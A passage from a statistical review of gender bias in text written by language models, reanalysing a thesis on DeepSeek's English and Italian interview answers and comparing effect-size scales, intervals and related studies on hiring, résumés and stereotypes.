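| Pride | 0.136 | 0.111 | 122.5% | +0.203 | +0.025 | +0.062 |
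| Achievement | 0.299 | 0.268 | 111.6% | +0.110 | +0.031 | +0.053 |
| Power | 0.313 | 0.293 | 106.7% | +0.065 | +0.020 | +0.034 |
| Money | 0.188 | 0.181 | 104.1% | +0.040 | +0.007 | +0.013 |
| Work | 1.037 | 1.014 | 102.3% | +0.023 | +0.023 | +0.020 |
| Politeness | 0.181 | 0.199 | 90.7% | −0.098 | −0.018 | −0.041 |
| Party | 0.223 | 0.247 | 90.0% | −0.105 | −0.024 | −0.049 |
| Help | 0.621 | 0.693 | 89.6% | −0.110 | −0.072 | −0.070 |
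| Friends | 0.438 | 0.497 | 88.2% | −0.126 | −0.059 | −0.080 |
| Sympathy | 0.107 | 0.130 | 82.3% | −0.195 | −0.023 | −0.066 |
| Affection | 0.207 | 0.300 | 69.0% | −0.371 | −0.093 | −0.171 |

The Italian differences are larger than the English ones on every scale. Across all 20 dimensions, the average intensity is 2.8 times as large in d, 2.7 times as large on the log scale and 2.1 times as large in raw terms. The Italian differences also appear within individual jobs, where Memon's percentages imply about 228 significant results in 1,180 tests, compared with about 59 expected by chance. The corresponding English count was barely above chance.

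### Which side is more intense?

Averaging the 13 Italian differences gives a different picture on each scale:

| Scale | Male-favouring | Female-favouring | Female-favouring, without affection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage difference, divided by women's average | 14.8% | 15.0% | 11.8% |
| Percentage difference, divided by men's average | 12.2% | 18.8% | 13.6% |
| Log ratio | 0.134 | 0.167 | 0.127 |
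| Raw difference | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Standardised difference (d) | 0.045 | 0.080 | 0.061 |

The male-favouring and female-favouring differences are nearly equal on the first scale, which measures how far Memon's printed ratios are from 100%. The female-favouring differences are larger on the other scales, ranging from a quarter larger (log ratio) to well over twice as large (raw difference).

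Men's aggression score is 31% higher than women's, while women's affection score is about 45% higher than men's. The log ratios, 0.27 and −0.37, show that the affection difference is larger. The two differences appear tied when men's scores are given as percentages of women's, because 131% for aggression and 69% for affection are both 31 points from 100%, but equal distances above and below 100% are not equal ratios.

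The result on the log scale depends heavily on affection, the largest female-favouring difference. Without it, the male-favouring side has slightly higher intensity (0.134 against 0.127). But it isn't quite fair to drop the largest difference from only one side, and dropping aggression too puts the female-favouring side ahead again (0.127 against 0.111). Measured in d, the female-favouring side is ahead with or without affection.

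The two scales give different results because the largest male-favouring ratios are for rare dimensions. Aggression, confusion and pride have the three highest ratios on the men's side and also the three lowest base rates. Confusion and help have almost the same d (0.067 and 0.070), but the log ratio for confusion is twice as large because words about help are eight times as common. The log scale therefore gives more weight to the male-favouring dimensions than d does, and neither scale is neutral.

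The ranking on the log scale also depends on which dimensions go into the average:

| Italian dimensions included | Log ratio: men's side | Log ratio: women's side | d: men's side | d: women's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 13 significant ones | 0.134 | 0.167 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| The 10 left after Bonferroni | 0.157 | 0.181 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| The 13 that would pass a t-test | 0.175 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.069 |
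| All 20 | 0.118 | 0.110 | 0.041 | 0.051 |

Using a t-test on the averages instead of the Mann-Whitney test would drop money and work, which have very small standardised differences (d). It would add strength and communication, which both favour women and have small ratios. That change would be enough to reverse the result on the log scale. Measured by d, the female-favouring differences are larger in every row.

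Neither interview study reports a test of the asymmetry itself. A rough test is possible here, because dividing a log ratio by its d gives the approximate coefficient of variation, which can be used to calculate a standard error. For the 13 significant dimensions, the female-favouring differences are larger by 0.034 on the log scale, with a 95% interval from about 0.002 to 0.066. This interval assumes that all the answers and dimensions are independent. A correlation of only 0.001 between answers that share a name would widen it enough to include zero.

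The lead in d is also 0.034, but its interval is much narrower, from about 0.022 to 0.047. The correlation within names would have to be about 0.02 before that interval included zero. Nobody has reported the actual correlation, and neither calculation allows for the selection of significant results. So d gives reasonable evidence that the female-favouring differences are larger in Italian, but the log ratio gives very little evidence either way.

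### How noticeable is the largest difference?

Affection has by far the largest d in either language, 0.171. If the scores followed bell curves, a random woman's answer would score higher than a random man's about 55% of the time. This probability of superiority is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of d/√2 = 0.121, which is 54.8%.

Most answers probably contain no affection words, so the scores can't really follow a bell curve. If the scores are word counts with a Poisson distribution, about 64% of man-woman pairs are tied and the probability of superiority is nearer 54%.

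Memon describes the scores as proportions of words, but several averages are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion. The scores may instead be raw word counts, which Empath returns by default, or percentages. The gap in affection is one extra word in every 11 answers if they are counts, or one in every 14 answers if they are percentages and a typical answer has 76 words, like the one printed for Judith.

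Using raw counts also affects the ratios, because longer answers score higher in every category. If men's answers were 1% longer, every score ratio would rise by about 1%. In English, the ratios for achievement, power, business, work and help are all between 100.9% and 101.4%, which a slight difference in length could produce. Normalised counts, which Fast and colleagues used when they demonstrated Empath on hotel reviews, avoid this problem.

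### Comparing the two languages

Aggression is the only dimension that significantly favours men in both languages, and Memon concludes that the Italian difference is stronger. That depends on the scale:

| Aggression | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Men's average | 0.626 | 0.074 |
| Women's average | 0.600 | 0.056 |
| Raw difference | 0.026 | 0.018 |
| Score ratio | 104.3% | 131.0% |
| d | 0.035 | 0.066 |

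Men's answers contain more aggression words in both languages. The raw difference is about 30% smaller in Italian than in English, but the percentage difference is seven times as large because aggression words are much rarer in the translated Italian answers. The standard deviation is also smaller, roughly 0.27 in Italian compared with 0.74 in English, which is why d nearly doubles.

Memon attributes the larger Italian differences mainly to grammatical gender. Many Italian job titles have two forms, such as *ingegnere* and *ingegnera* for a male and a female engineer, and her prompts used the form that matched the name. The Italian model therefore often had two cues to the applicant's gender, and an effect of the extra cue would look like an effect of the language. Some titles, such as *farmacista* (pharmacist) and *elettricista* (electrician), are the same for both genders, so comparing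 these jobs with the rest would be a simple check.

Translation is another possible cause. Empath's lists are in English, so Memon had DeepSeek translate every Italian answer before scoring it. Italian applicants often reveal their gender through the endings of the adjectives they use to describe themselves, so DeepSeek could have chosen slightly different English words for men and women. Memon argues that translation is unlikely to be the main cause because all the significant differences fit the stereotypes. But DeepSeek also wrote the answers, and if the same stereotypes affected its translations, they would push the scores in the same direction.

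Other research gives the grammatical explanation little support. Memon cites *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2025), which found larger gender disparities in Persian than in English in all four models tested. She describes Persian as grammatically gendered, but it has no grammatical gender and uses the same word for "he" and "she". The result suggests that differences can be larger in another language even when that language lacks grammatical gender.

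German has separate job titles for men and women, yet *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) reports no broad gender differences in agentic or communal words in German résumés written by language models. That study used German word lists, so it needed no translation. However, résumés may leave a model less room than interview answers do to describe someone's personality.

### Errors in the printed results

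Four of the Italian dimensions have averages that contradict their ratios:

| Dimension | Men's average | Women's average | Ratio from these averages | Printed ratio | Printed d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.033 | 0.030 | 110.0% | 90.3% | −0.018 |
| Travelling | 0.240 | 0.235 | 102.1% | 98.1% | −0.009 |
| Strength | 0.406 | 0.380 | 106.8% | 93.5% | −0.039 |
| Independence | 0.198 | 0.188 | 105.3% | 95.3% | −0.019 |

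Swapping the two averages makes the ratios agree, apart from rounding. The negative values of d also fit the printed ratios, so the averages are probably the wrong way round. None of the four is significant, so the error doesn't affect the averages for the 13 significant dimensions, but it does affect an average over all 20. If the printed ratios are right, the men's side has a slightly larger average on the log scale, as in the earlier table (0.118 against 0.110). If the printed averages are right, the women's side has a clearly larger average (0.135 against 0.098).

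All four are agentic dimensions, so higher scores for women go against the stereotype. One of Memon's main conclusions is that all the significant differences conform to stereotypes in both languages, but if the printed ratios are right, this depends on the choice of test. Women's Italian answers would then have scored higher on strength, with a d larger than the one for power. The Mann-Whitney test gives this difference a p-value of .142, but a t-test would give about .001.

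Her conformity rates for job categories are much lower, but seem too low. In English, education and training had one significant result across three jobs, so the rate should be either 0% or 100%. The thesis gives 33.3%, the figure you get by counting the two jobs with no significant differences as 0%.

The thesis also has smaller errors. Memon gives the average d of the significant dimensions as 0.032 in English and 0.067 in Italian, but her table entries average 0.035 and 0.061, so the Italian figure is 1.7 times the English one, not 2.1 times. The Italian job table covers 59 jobs, not 60. The thesis reports 14,705 answers for each gender but a total of 29,411 instead of 29,410. It also says that cleaning removed exactly 589 answers in each language, which seems unlikely. Memon has published the answers and the code, so all of this can be fixed.

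### What this means for the original claim

Memon presents her results as confirming the trends that Kong and colleagues found, and they largely do confirm the direction of the differences. With a different dictionary and a model from a different company, she also found that men's answers tended to score higher on agentic dimensions and women's on communal ones.

The claim that intensity is "much higher" for men did not replicate in either language. English had only one significant male-favouring difference, and it was small. Across the 13 significant dimensions in Italian, the male-favouring differences were at most equal in size to the female-favouring ones, even on the scale most favourable to men. They were larger only for particular choices of dimensions, and never when measured in d.

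This doesn't show that the original finding was wrong. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet may have behaved differently from DeepSeek, and a pronoun may have a stronger effect than a name. Kong and colleagues compared the differences for each question separately, while Memon's figures combine all five. She also leaves out several dimensions that the original asymmetry could depend on, including risk and fulfil on the men's side and pronouns and verbs on the women's.

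A more recent study, *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), also found no clearly larger difference on the men's side. It examined how five models, one of them from DeepSeek, explained their hiring decisions on matched résumés. Warmth adjectives made up a larger share for women, by 0.84 to 2.28 percentage points, and agency adjectives a larger share for men, by 0.33 to 2.09 points. These are raw differences, and ratios could rank the two sides differently. Some of the adjectives may also repeat descriptions the researchers put in the résumés.

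The most useful next step would be to run LIWC on Memon's published English answers, which would take little work and would score a second set of answers on the original dimensions. If the male-favouring differences then came out larger, her results would probably differ because of the dictionary and the choice of dimensions. If they didn't, the models and the prompts would be the next explanations to examine.

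## When the asymmetry is in the model: evidence and causes

Rare words, chance and selection can all make male-favouring differences look larger than female-favouring ones. But the asymmetry could also be real, with the model changing its writing more in one direction than the other. The most likely causes are the text it learned from, the later training that made it an assistant, the task it is given and the language it writes in.

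### Raising men or lowering women

A score ratio compares men's answers with women's, so it can't show which group's answers the model has changed. Suppose achievement words make up 3% of men's answers and 2% of women's. If they make up 2% of answers when the prompt gives no gender, the model is adding them for men, but if they make up 3%, it is removing them for women. Telling these cases apart requires a neutral baseline, which neither interview study had.

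In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) wrote four short biographies of recent graduates, each with two agentic and two communal experiences. They then had Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, write a career plan for each biography under 100 men's names and 100 women's names.

The model did this under two sets of instructions. One told it not to be biased or suggest stereotypical jobs. The other told it to believe that men are naturally driven and suited to leadership, and that women are naturally warm and suited to collaborative roles. A classifier (a second, smaller model) then labelled every sentence as agentic or communal. A plan's agency score is the share of its sentences that are agentic:

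| Instructions | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid stereotypes | 0.610 | 0.591 | 0.019 |
| Apply stereotypes | 0.631 | 0.288 | 0.343 |
| Change | +0.021 | −0.303 | +0.324 |

The fall in women's scores accounts for about 94% of the increase in the gap, and the small rise in men's scores could be chance (p = .086). The instructions stereotyped both genders to a similar degree, so their wording doesn't obviously explain why only women's plans changed.

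The baseline is imperfect because instructions that forbid stereotyping may produce different text from no instructions at all, and because every prompt still named a man or a woman. The experiment also tested only one model, which was told to stereotype and may behave differently without that instruction.

### How changing one gender's text can make one side more intense

This result concerns female-favouring dimensions as well as male-favouring ones. The classifier has only two labels, so women's communal share rose from 0.409 to 0.712, exactly as much as their agentic share fell. Under the stereotyping instructions, the log ratio is 0.78 for agentic sentences, which favour men, and 0.66 for communal ones, which favour women. The male-favouring difference is larger on this scale, although a single change produced both.

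The same thing can happen with word counts. Suppose that a model's neutral interview answer has four achievement words and four words about warmth. The model then changes only one gender's answers, by swapping two words of one type for two of the other:

| Whose answers change | Achievement words (men, women) | Warmth words (men, women) | Male-favouring log ratio | Female-favouring log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
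| Women's | 4, 2 | 4, 6 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Men's | 6, 4 | 2, 4 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

A drop from four words to two is a twofold difference, while a rise from four to six is only a 1.5-fold difference. If models mostly adjust women's answers, removing some words and adding others in equal numbers, the male-favouring ratios will be larger. That could help explain what Kong and colleagues found, and the asymmetry would then come from the models' behaviour rather than from rare words or significance tests. It would still depend on using ratios, because the raw difference is two words in both directions. This explanation also assumes that the two types of word start out equally common.

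### The choice of baseline

Hossain and colleagues also ran the experiment with people. They asked 123 university students to write one career plan each, either without AI, with the model under the instructions to avoid stereotypes, or with the model under the stereotyping instructions. The average agency scores were:

| Help from AI | Plans for men | Plans for women |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 |
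| Model told to avoid stereotypes | 0.676 | 0.644 |
| Model told to apply stereotypes | 0.723 | 0.481 |

Women's agency scores were much lower with the stereotyping assistant than with the other assistant or without AI. Men's scores with the stereotyping assistant were 0.047 higher than with the other assistant but 0.027 lower than without AI. A researcher could therefore report that the stereotyping assistant slightly raised or slightly lowered men's agency, depending on the baseline.

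Neither of those differences in men's scores was statistically significant. But with about 20 plans in each group, the study could reliably detect only very large differences (d of about 0.9 or more). The study therefore gives good evidence that the assistant affected what students wrote about women, but little evidence that it had no effect on what they wrote about men.

### The male default

One possible reason a model would change its text about women but not its text about men is a *male default*. People often treat a man as the standard case and mention gender only when the person is a woman, as in "female engineer". A model that learned from such writing might use its ordinary description of an engineer for men and adjust it for women.

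The jobs recommended in Hossain and colleagues' experiment fit this idea. Under the instructions to avoid stereotypes, 67.5% of the model's plans for each gender recommended a male-dominated job, meaning one in which men make up more than 60% of US workers. Under 3% of plans for either gender recommended a female-dominated job, one with a similar majority of women. Under the stereotyping instructions, 93.5% of women's plans recommended a female-dominated job. The share of men's plans recommending a male-dominated job fell to 54.5%, so men's plans did not become more stereotypical.

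The model's standard plan was therefore already much like its plan for a man. But the biographies may partly explain this. One graduate had won a hackathon and another had built a circuit prototype, so engineering and computing jobs would be sensible suggestions for anyone with those experiences. The experiment also can't show that the model learned its default from human writing.

A male default in interview answers is easy to test for. If the model has one, its answers to a prompt that uses only "the applicant", with no name or pronoun, should resemble men's answers more closely than women's.

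### Imitating human writing

A model could also pick up gender differences by imitating people, who write differently about men and women. For example, the students who worked without AI read the same biographies, but 75% of the sentences in their plans for men were agentic, compared with 63% in their plans for women.

In *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, Wan and Chang (2024) found a gap in the same direction in human-written biographies and in students' online reviews of professors. They then had three models of the time, ChatGPT, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, write both types of text. For each type, at least one model produced a larger gap than the human writers did.

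Wan and Chang conclude that models tend to be more biased than people, but the comparison has weaknesses. The men and women in the human-written biographies had different careers, so some of the gap may come from their lives rather than the writers' attitudes. Wan and Chang couldn't find a public collection of human-written reference letters, so the "human" letters they used were written by language models from detailed biographies for an earlier study.

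These results also don't show whether male-favouring or female-favouring differences are larger in human writing, because Wan and Chang use a single score, the percentage of agentic sentences minus the percentage of communal ones. Their texts also describe other people, whereas an interview answer imitates someone talking about themselves. The closest human equivalent would be real interview answers from men and women, scored with the same dictionary. If those also had larger male-favouring differences, imitation of human answers would be a good candidate for the cause.

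### Both sides in reference letters

The earlier letter study does allow a rough comparison of the two sides. Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, had ChatGPT write 120 reference letters from prompts that gave little more than a name, gender, age and occupation. They counted words from nine lists and calculated odds ratios, which are above 1 when a list's words are more common in men's letters:

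| Favours men | Odds ratio | Favours women | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | 1.25 | Personal | 0.84 |
| Agentic | 1.18 | Feminine | 0.85 |
| Ability | 1.08 | Communal | 0.91 |
| Leadership | 1.07 | | |
| Standout | 1.06 | | |

The ninth list, professional words, had a ratio of 1.00. On the log scale, the average intensity is 0.12 for the five male-favouring lists and 0.14 for the three female-favouring ones, so the two sides are about equal. If we compare only the agentic and communal lists, the male-favouring side is well ahead, at 0.17 against 0.09. With 120 letters and no confidence intervals, neither result is strong evidence, but here too, which side looks more intense depends on the choice of dimensions.

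Wan and colleagues also argue that models add to gender bias when they make things up. They had ChatGPT and Alpaca, an early open model, write letters from real biographies, with the genders swapped in some versions. They then compared each full letter with the sentences in it that the biography did not support. In ChatGPT's letters, the unsupported sentences were more positive than the full letter for men and less agentic than the full letter for women.

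These tests don't show that inventing details widened the gap between men and women, because ChatGPT's inventions were apparently more positive and less agentic for both. Wan and colleagues used one-sided tests, checking only whether the invented sentences scored higher than the full letter for men and lower for women. The p-values for men's agency and women's positivity were both 1.00, which on a one-sided test means the difference ran strongly in the other direction.

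### Tuning after pretraining

Once a model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to behave like an assistant, a stage called *tuning*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer.

Tuning could make gender differences lopsided if it discouraged some stereotypes more than others. For example, if the people comparing answers objected to descriptions of women as emotional but didn't notice descriptions of men as ambitious, the tuned model would keep most of its male-favouring differences and lose many of its female-favouring ones.

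Fulgu and Capraro made a similar claim in 2024 about a different asymmetry. They asked three OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, who might have written a stereotypically masculine or feminine phrase. The models often attributed masculine phrases to girls but seldom attributed feminine phrases to boys. The researchers thought this was due to tuning rather than the training text.

In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) repeated the test on ten models released between April 2025 and June 2026. They used 20 pairs of phrases in the style of a young child, such as a phrase about a favourite doll paired with one about a Superman figure. They gave each phrase to each model ten times and asked for the writer's name, age and gender.

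They scored the answers with an *inclusivity index*. A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary writer as 0.5. The index for a phrase is the average distance between the model's answers and the stereotypical answer:

I = mean(|stereotypical answer − actual answer|).

If a model imagines a boy for the Superman phrase nine times and a girl once, the index is 0.1. An index of 0 means that the model always follows the stereotype, and an index of 1 means that it always goes against it. *Asymmetry* here is a difference between the average index for masculine phrases and the average for feminine ones:

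| Model | Masculine phrases | Feminine phrases | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.391 | 0.158 | .001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.275 | 0.065 | .034 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.013 | 0.311 | .003 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.038 | 0.315 | .008 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0.000 | 0.250 | .008 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.198 | 0.158 | .600 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.135 | 0.160 | .800 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.085 | 0.075 | .871 |
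| GPT-5.5 | 0.093 | 0.098 | .937 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.120 | 0.115 | .956 |

Of the ten models, two went against masculine stereotypes more readily than feminine ones, as the older OpenAI models had. Three showed the opposite pattern, and five showed no significant difference. After a Bonferroni correction for ten tests, only the differences for Mistral Small 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would remain significant, and they are in opposite directions.

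If tuning caused the original asymmetry, it clearly doesn't affect every model the same way. But the ten models also differ in their training text, and Bolzoni and Capraro say they can't explain the variation because the companies keep their methods private. Their results are evidence against a general rule about tuned models, but don't show what tuning did to any one of them.

### Why a lopsided index doesn't mean lopsided writing

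The inclusivity index measures which gender a model infers from a text, while the interview studies measure what the model writes for a given gender. A model can therefore be lopsided on the index and balanced in the interview studies.

Suppose a model treats each masculine phrase as nine times as likely from a boy as from a girl, and each feminine phrase as nine times as likely from a girl as from a boy. The two stereotypes are equally strong, but suppose the model generally picks girls 70% of the time. For a masculine phrase, the odds of a boy are then 9 × 0.3/0.7, or about 3.9 to 1, so the model should still pick a girl 21% of the time. For a feminine phrase, the odds of a girl are 9 × 0.7/0.3, or 21 to 1, so it should pick a boy less than 5% of the time.

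These figures are not far from Claude Sonnet 4.6's indices of 0.275 and 0.065. A general preference for imagining girls could therefore produce this kind of asymmetry even if the model associated particular language equally strongly with each gender.

A model's behaviour on one task also poorly predicts its behaviour on another. Bolzoni and Capraro asked the same ten models whether it would be acceptable to abuse someone to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-5.5, which was almost perfectly balanced on the phrases, averaged 6.10 out of 7 for agreement when the victim was a man and 1.04 when the victim was a woman. DeepSeek V4-Flash was lopsided on the phrases but answered 7 every time for both male and female victims.

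Efforts to make a model fairer can have uneven effects too. Wan and Chang added an instruction to their prompts to avoid gender and racial bias in agentic and communal language. Across the three types of text, average gender bias fell by more than half in ChatGPT and Llama 3 but rose by about a third in Mistral. In ChatGPT's reviews of white professors, the gap reversed, from 5.6 points in men's favour to 16.8 in women's. Prompting differs from tuning, but these results make it more plausible that tuning could reduce one stereotype and leave another unchanged or even reverse it.

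### The same models on different tasks

The task can determine whether a gender difference appears at all. In the recruitment experiment by Kitahara and Yamaguchi, models rated jobs lower for women when the advert used agentic wording. Men's ratings changed less:

| Wording of the advert | Men | Women | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic | 6.85 | 6.72 | Men, by 0.13 |
| Communal | 7.11 | 7.53 | Women, by 0.42 |

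Kitahara and Yamaguchi say that agentic wording lowered women's ratings. Their study had no neutral adverts, so the result could equally mean that communal wording raised them. The gender gap is larger for the communal adverts, where it favours women.

They also tested each gender separately, and the effect of wording was significant for women but not for men. A significant effect and a non-significant one can be similar in size, so these tests don't establish that the effect differed between the genders. That depends on the difference between the two effects, which is 0.82 − 0.26 = 0.56 points. A rough calculation from the published effect sizes, treating all the ratings as independent, gives a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 1.0. Wording probably mattered more for women, but how much more is very uncertain.

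The effect on women disappeared when the models played the job seeker and rated their own interest in the same adverts. The average rating was 8.35 for agentic adverts and 8.47 for communal ones. Kitahara and Yamaguchi suggest that judging someone else prompts more stereotyping than speaking in the first person, though they did not test this. Generated interview answers are also in the first person, so findings about how models judge or describe candidates may not apply to them.

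### When a language offers an uneven choice of words

The German résumé study, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, found no consistent differences in agentic or communal words, but the résumés still differed by gender. After removing names and merging the male and female forms of job titles, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict the gender of the name in the prompt. It was right for 83% of résumés by GPT-4o-mini and 88% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, compared with 50% for random guessing.

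The most reliable clue was *Fachkraft*, a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which was typical of women's résumés. Men were more likely to be described with a gendered form of the word, presumably *Fachmann*, in GPT-4o-mini's résumés and as a *Profi* in Gemini's.

The available words may be the reason. A writer who finds the female form *Fachfrau* awkward can switch to *Fachkraft*, but has no similar reason to avoid *Fachmann*. This is a guess, but it shows how a language could lead a model to depart from its usual wording for only one gender. Italian also has many paired job titles, so something similar could have contributed to the larger differences in Memon's Italian answers.

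A dictionary would not detect this difference if all these words were in the same category or in none. The same résumés can therefore have a very large gender difference in a single word and no clear difference on any agentic or communal dimension.

### Studies in which models favour women

Several studies report that models favour women, which may seem to contradict a finding of stronger male-favouring differences. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, then repeated the test with the names swapped. The models selected the woman in 56.9% of 30,690 decisions, and every model selected the woman more often than the man.

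When Rozado had the models rate the CVs one at a time instead, women's average score was only negligibly higher. A forced choice can greatly magnify a weak preference. If two CVs are equally good, even a tiny preference for one name may decide the outcome, while on a ten-point scale both candidates would usually get the same score.

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *From Structured Prompts to Open Narratives*, asked six models for the opening of a story about a person in a given job, 75 times for each of 100 jobs. At least 80% of the characters were women in 58 of the jobs, while only five jobs had a similar majority of men.

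The models added women to nearly every job, but the differences between jobs still largely followed gender stereotypes. When Chen and colleagues ranked the jobs by their share of male characters, the order was similar to the one from people's ratings of how male each job seems. The rank correlations ranged from 0.63 to 0.73, where 1 would be an identical order. Chen and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately increased the number of women, but they did not test this.

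*With a Grain of SALT* (Arif, Khan and colleagues, 2024) combined several tasks to test four Llama and Gemma models for gender bias. The models wrote debates between a man and a woman and then picked the winner. They also wrote debates in which one side had to defend an immoral position. Another model judged their career advice, solutions to problems and CVs after removing signs of gender. The score was men's wins minus their losses, divided by the number of comparisons, and it ranged from −0.18 to −0.44. If there were no ties, women won 59% to 72% of comparisons.

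All three studies measure which gender a model selects, writes about or presents more favourably, but not how much particular types of language differ between texts for men and texts for women. A model could choose the female candidate in most pairs and still write interview answers with many more achievement words for men. It could also put women in most of its stories but describe them in highly stereotypical terms.

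### Which causes have experiments tested?

An experiment can identify a cause only if the researchers change that cause and hold everything else constant. Some of the explanations have had this kind of test, at least in part:

| Possible cause | What researchers varied | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Changing women's text more than men's | Instructions to avoid or apply stereotypes | Whether models do this without instructions |
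| Training text, including a male default | Nothing; they compared human and model writing | Whether the human writing caused the models' differences |
| Tuning | Nothing; they compared finished models | Whether tuning weakens one side's stereotypes more |
| Task | Wording of adverts, the model's role, one CV or two | Whether the effects extend to word choice in interview answers |
| Language | Nothing; the résumé study used only German | Whether gendered vocabulary makes one side's differences larger |

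Even the experiments in the first and fourth rows measured agency scores, ratings or choices, not intensity asymmetry across a set of dimensions. Applying their results to the 2024 interview study therefore requires a further inference.

Some developers of open-weight models release both the original model and the tuned version, which makes a more direct experiment possible. A researcher could have both versions write interview answers for men, for women and for an applicant of unstated gender. The original model continues text and does not reliably follow instructions, so both versions would need a prompt written as the opening of an interview transcript.

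The neutral answers would show whether each difference came from changing men's text or women's. Comparing the original model with the tuned version would show what tuning did. If the original model already had larger male-favouring differences, tuning could not be their only source, and the training text would be the most likely one. If the larger differences appeared only in the tuned version, tuning would have to be at least part of the cause.

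## Reading size and significance together

A table of gender differences usually gives a size and a p-value for each dimension. To read the two together, a researcher first has to decide how large a difference would need to be to matter. Suppose the answer is 10%, so that a log ratio within 0.095 of zero in either direction counts as small. Every dimension then falls into one of four cases, and Memon's results include an example of each:

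| Case | Dimension | Score ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and significant | Affection (Italian) | 0.69 | 0.66 to 0.73 |
| Large, not significant | Confusion (English) | 1.155 | 0.94 to 1.42 |
| Small and significant | Aggression (English) | 1.043 | 1.01 to 1.07 |
| Small, not significant | Travelling (English) | 1.045 | 1.00 to 1.09 |

These intervals are rough because they use coefficients of variation calculated from Memon's ratios and values of d. They also treat all answers as independent, so the true intervals are probably wider.

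The difference in affection is large and well established. Even at the end of the interval closest to equality, women's answers score 38% higher than men's. It is still unclear what causes the difference and whether it affects anyone. DeepSeek translated the Italian answers before Memon scored them, so the translation may have contributed.

For confusion, the data are compatible with anything from men scoring 6% lower to men scoring 42% higher. They don't establish that men's answers express more confusion, or that there is no difference. The experiment was too small for such a rare category. Detecting a true difference of 15.5% with 80% power would take about 61,000 answers for each gender, four times as many as Memon had. A larger experiment may not be worthwhile, since the difference amounts to less than one extra word in every 300 answers.

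Large samples often produce differences that are statistically significant but small, like the one for aggression. The model probably does respond to the name, but the p-value of .004 doesn't make this a strong bias, because men's answers are unlikely to score more than about 7% higher. A researcher could still use the difference to study how the model works, for example by checking whether a change in training removes it.

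Reading a result like the one for travelling as "no difference" is reasonable only when the interval is narrow. Here it runs from almost no difference to a 9% difference, so a difference of more than 10% is unlikely. With 500 answers for each gender, the same ratio would have had an interval from 0.82 to 1.34, and we would have learned almost nothing from the experiment.

### Why an interval is more useful than a p-value

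Suppose two dimensions both have a p-value of about .01. The first has a log ratio of 0.026 with a standard error of 0.01, and the second has a log ratio of 0.26 with a standard error of 0.1. The intervals put men's scores 0.6% to 4.7% higher on the first dimension and 7% to 58% higher on the second. The p-value is the same because it depends only on the log ratio divided by its standard error.

If an interval for the log ratio excludes zero, the averages differ significantly, so the interval gives roughly the same information as a p-value. It also shows the size of the difference, which can't be worked out from a p-value alone.

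The interval describes averages and the Mann-Whitney test uses ranks, so they can lead to different conclusions, as they do for party words in English. Reporting the probability of superiority as well helps in such cases.

### Testing against the smallest difference that matters

An ordinary significance test checks whether a true difference of zero could explain the data. Two other tests replace zero with a threshold the researcher chooses.

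An *equivalence test* looks for evidence that a difference is smaller than the threshold. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the range that counts as small. For travelling in English, the log ratio is 0.044, its standard error is about 0.023 and the range is −0.095 to 0.095:

1. The log ratio is 0.051 below the upper end, which is 2.2 standard errors. The one-sided p-value is .014.
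2. It is 0.139 above the lower end, which is 6.0 standard errors. The one-sided p-value is below .001.
3. Both p-values are below .05, so the researcher can conclude that the difference is under 10% in either direction.

A shortcut is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the range. Here it runs from 0.006 to 0.082, so it does. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate. But the result is fragile, because a correlation of about 0.003 between answers that share a name would widen the interval enough for the test to fail.

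A *minimum-effect test* checks whether a difference is larger than the threshold. For aggression in Italian, the log ratio is 0.270, which is 0.175 above the threshold. The standard error is about 0.048, so the gap is 3.6 standard errors and the one-sided p-value is below .001. Men's Italian answers very probably score more than 10% higher on aggression, again assuming independent answers.

The result for achievement in Italian is less clear. Its log ratio of 0.110 is 4.5 standard errors above zero but only 0.6 standard errors above the 10% threshold, which gives a p-value of .27 on the minimum-effect test. The equivalence test is not significant either. There is strong evidence of a difference, but it could be larger or smaller than 10%.

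Both tests depend heavily on the threshold and the scale it uses. Men's aggression score in Italian is 31% higher than women's, but if Memon's scores are word counts, that is only about one extra word in every 55 answers. If the smallest difference that mattered were one word in every ten answers, this one would easily pass an equivalence test. The difference is clearly large enough to matter as a ratio but clearly too small as a word count, so researchers need to choose the threshold's scale as well as its value before they see the results.

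To choose the smallest difference that matters, researchers could show people pairs of answers and find the smallest difference they notice, or find the smallest one that changes a hiring decision. Comparing two random groups of men's names would also help, because it would show how much answers vary for reasons other than gender. That comparison gives a lower limit for the difference an experiment can attribute to gender, but it doesn't show how large a difference has to be to matter.

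### Putting every dimension on one plot

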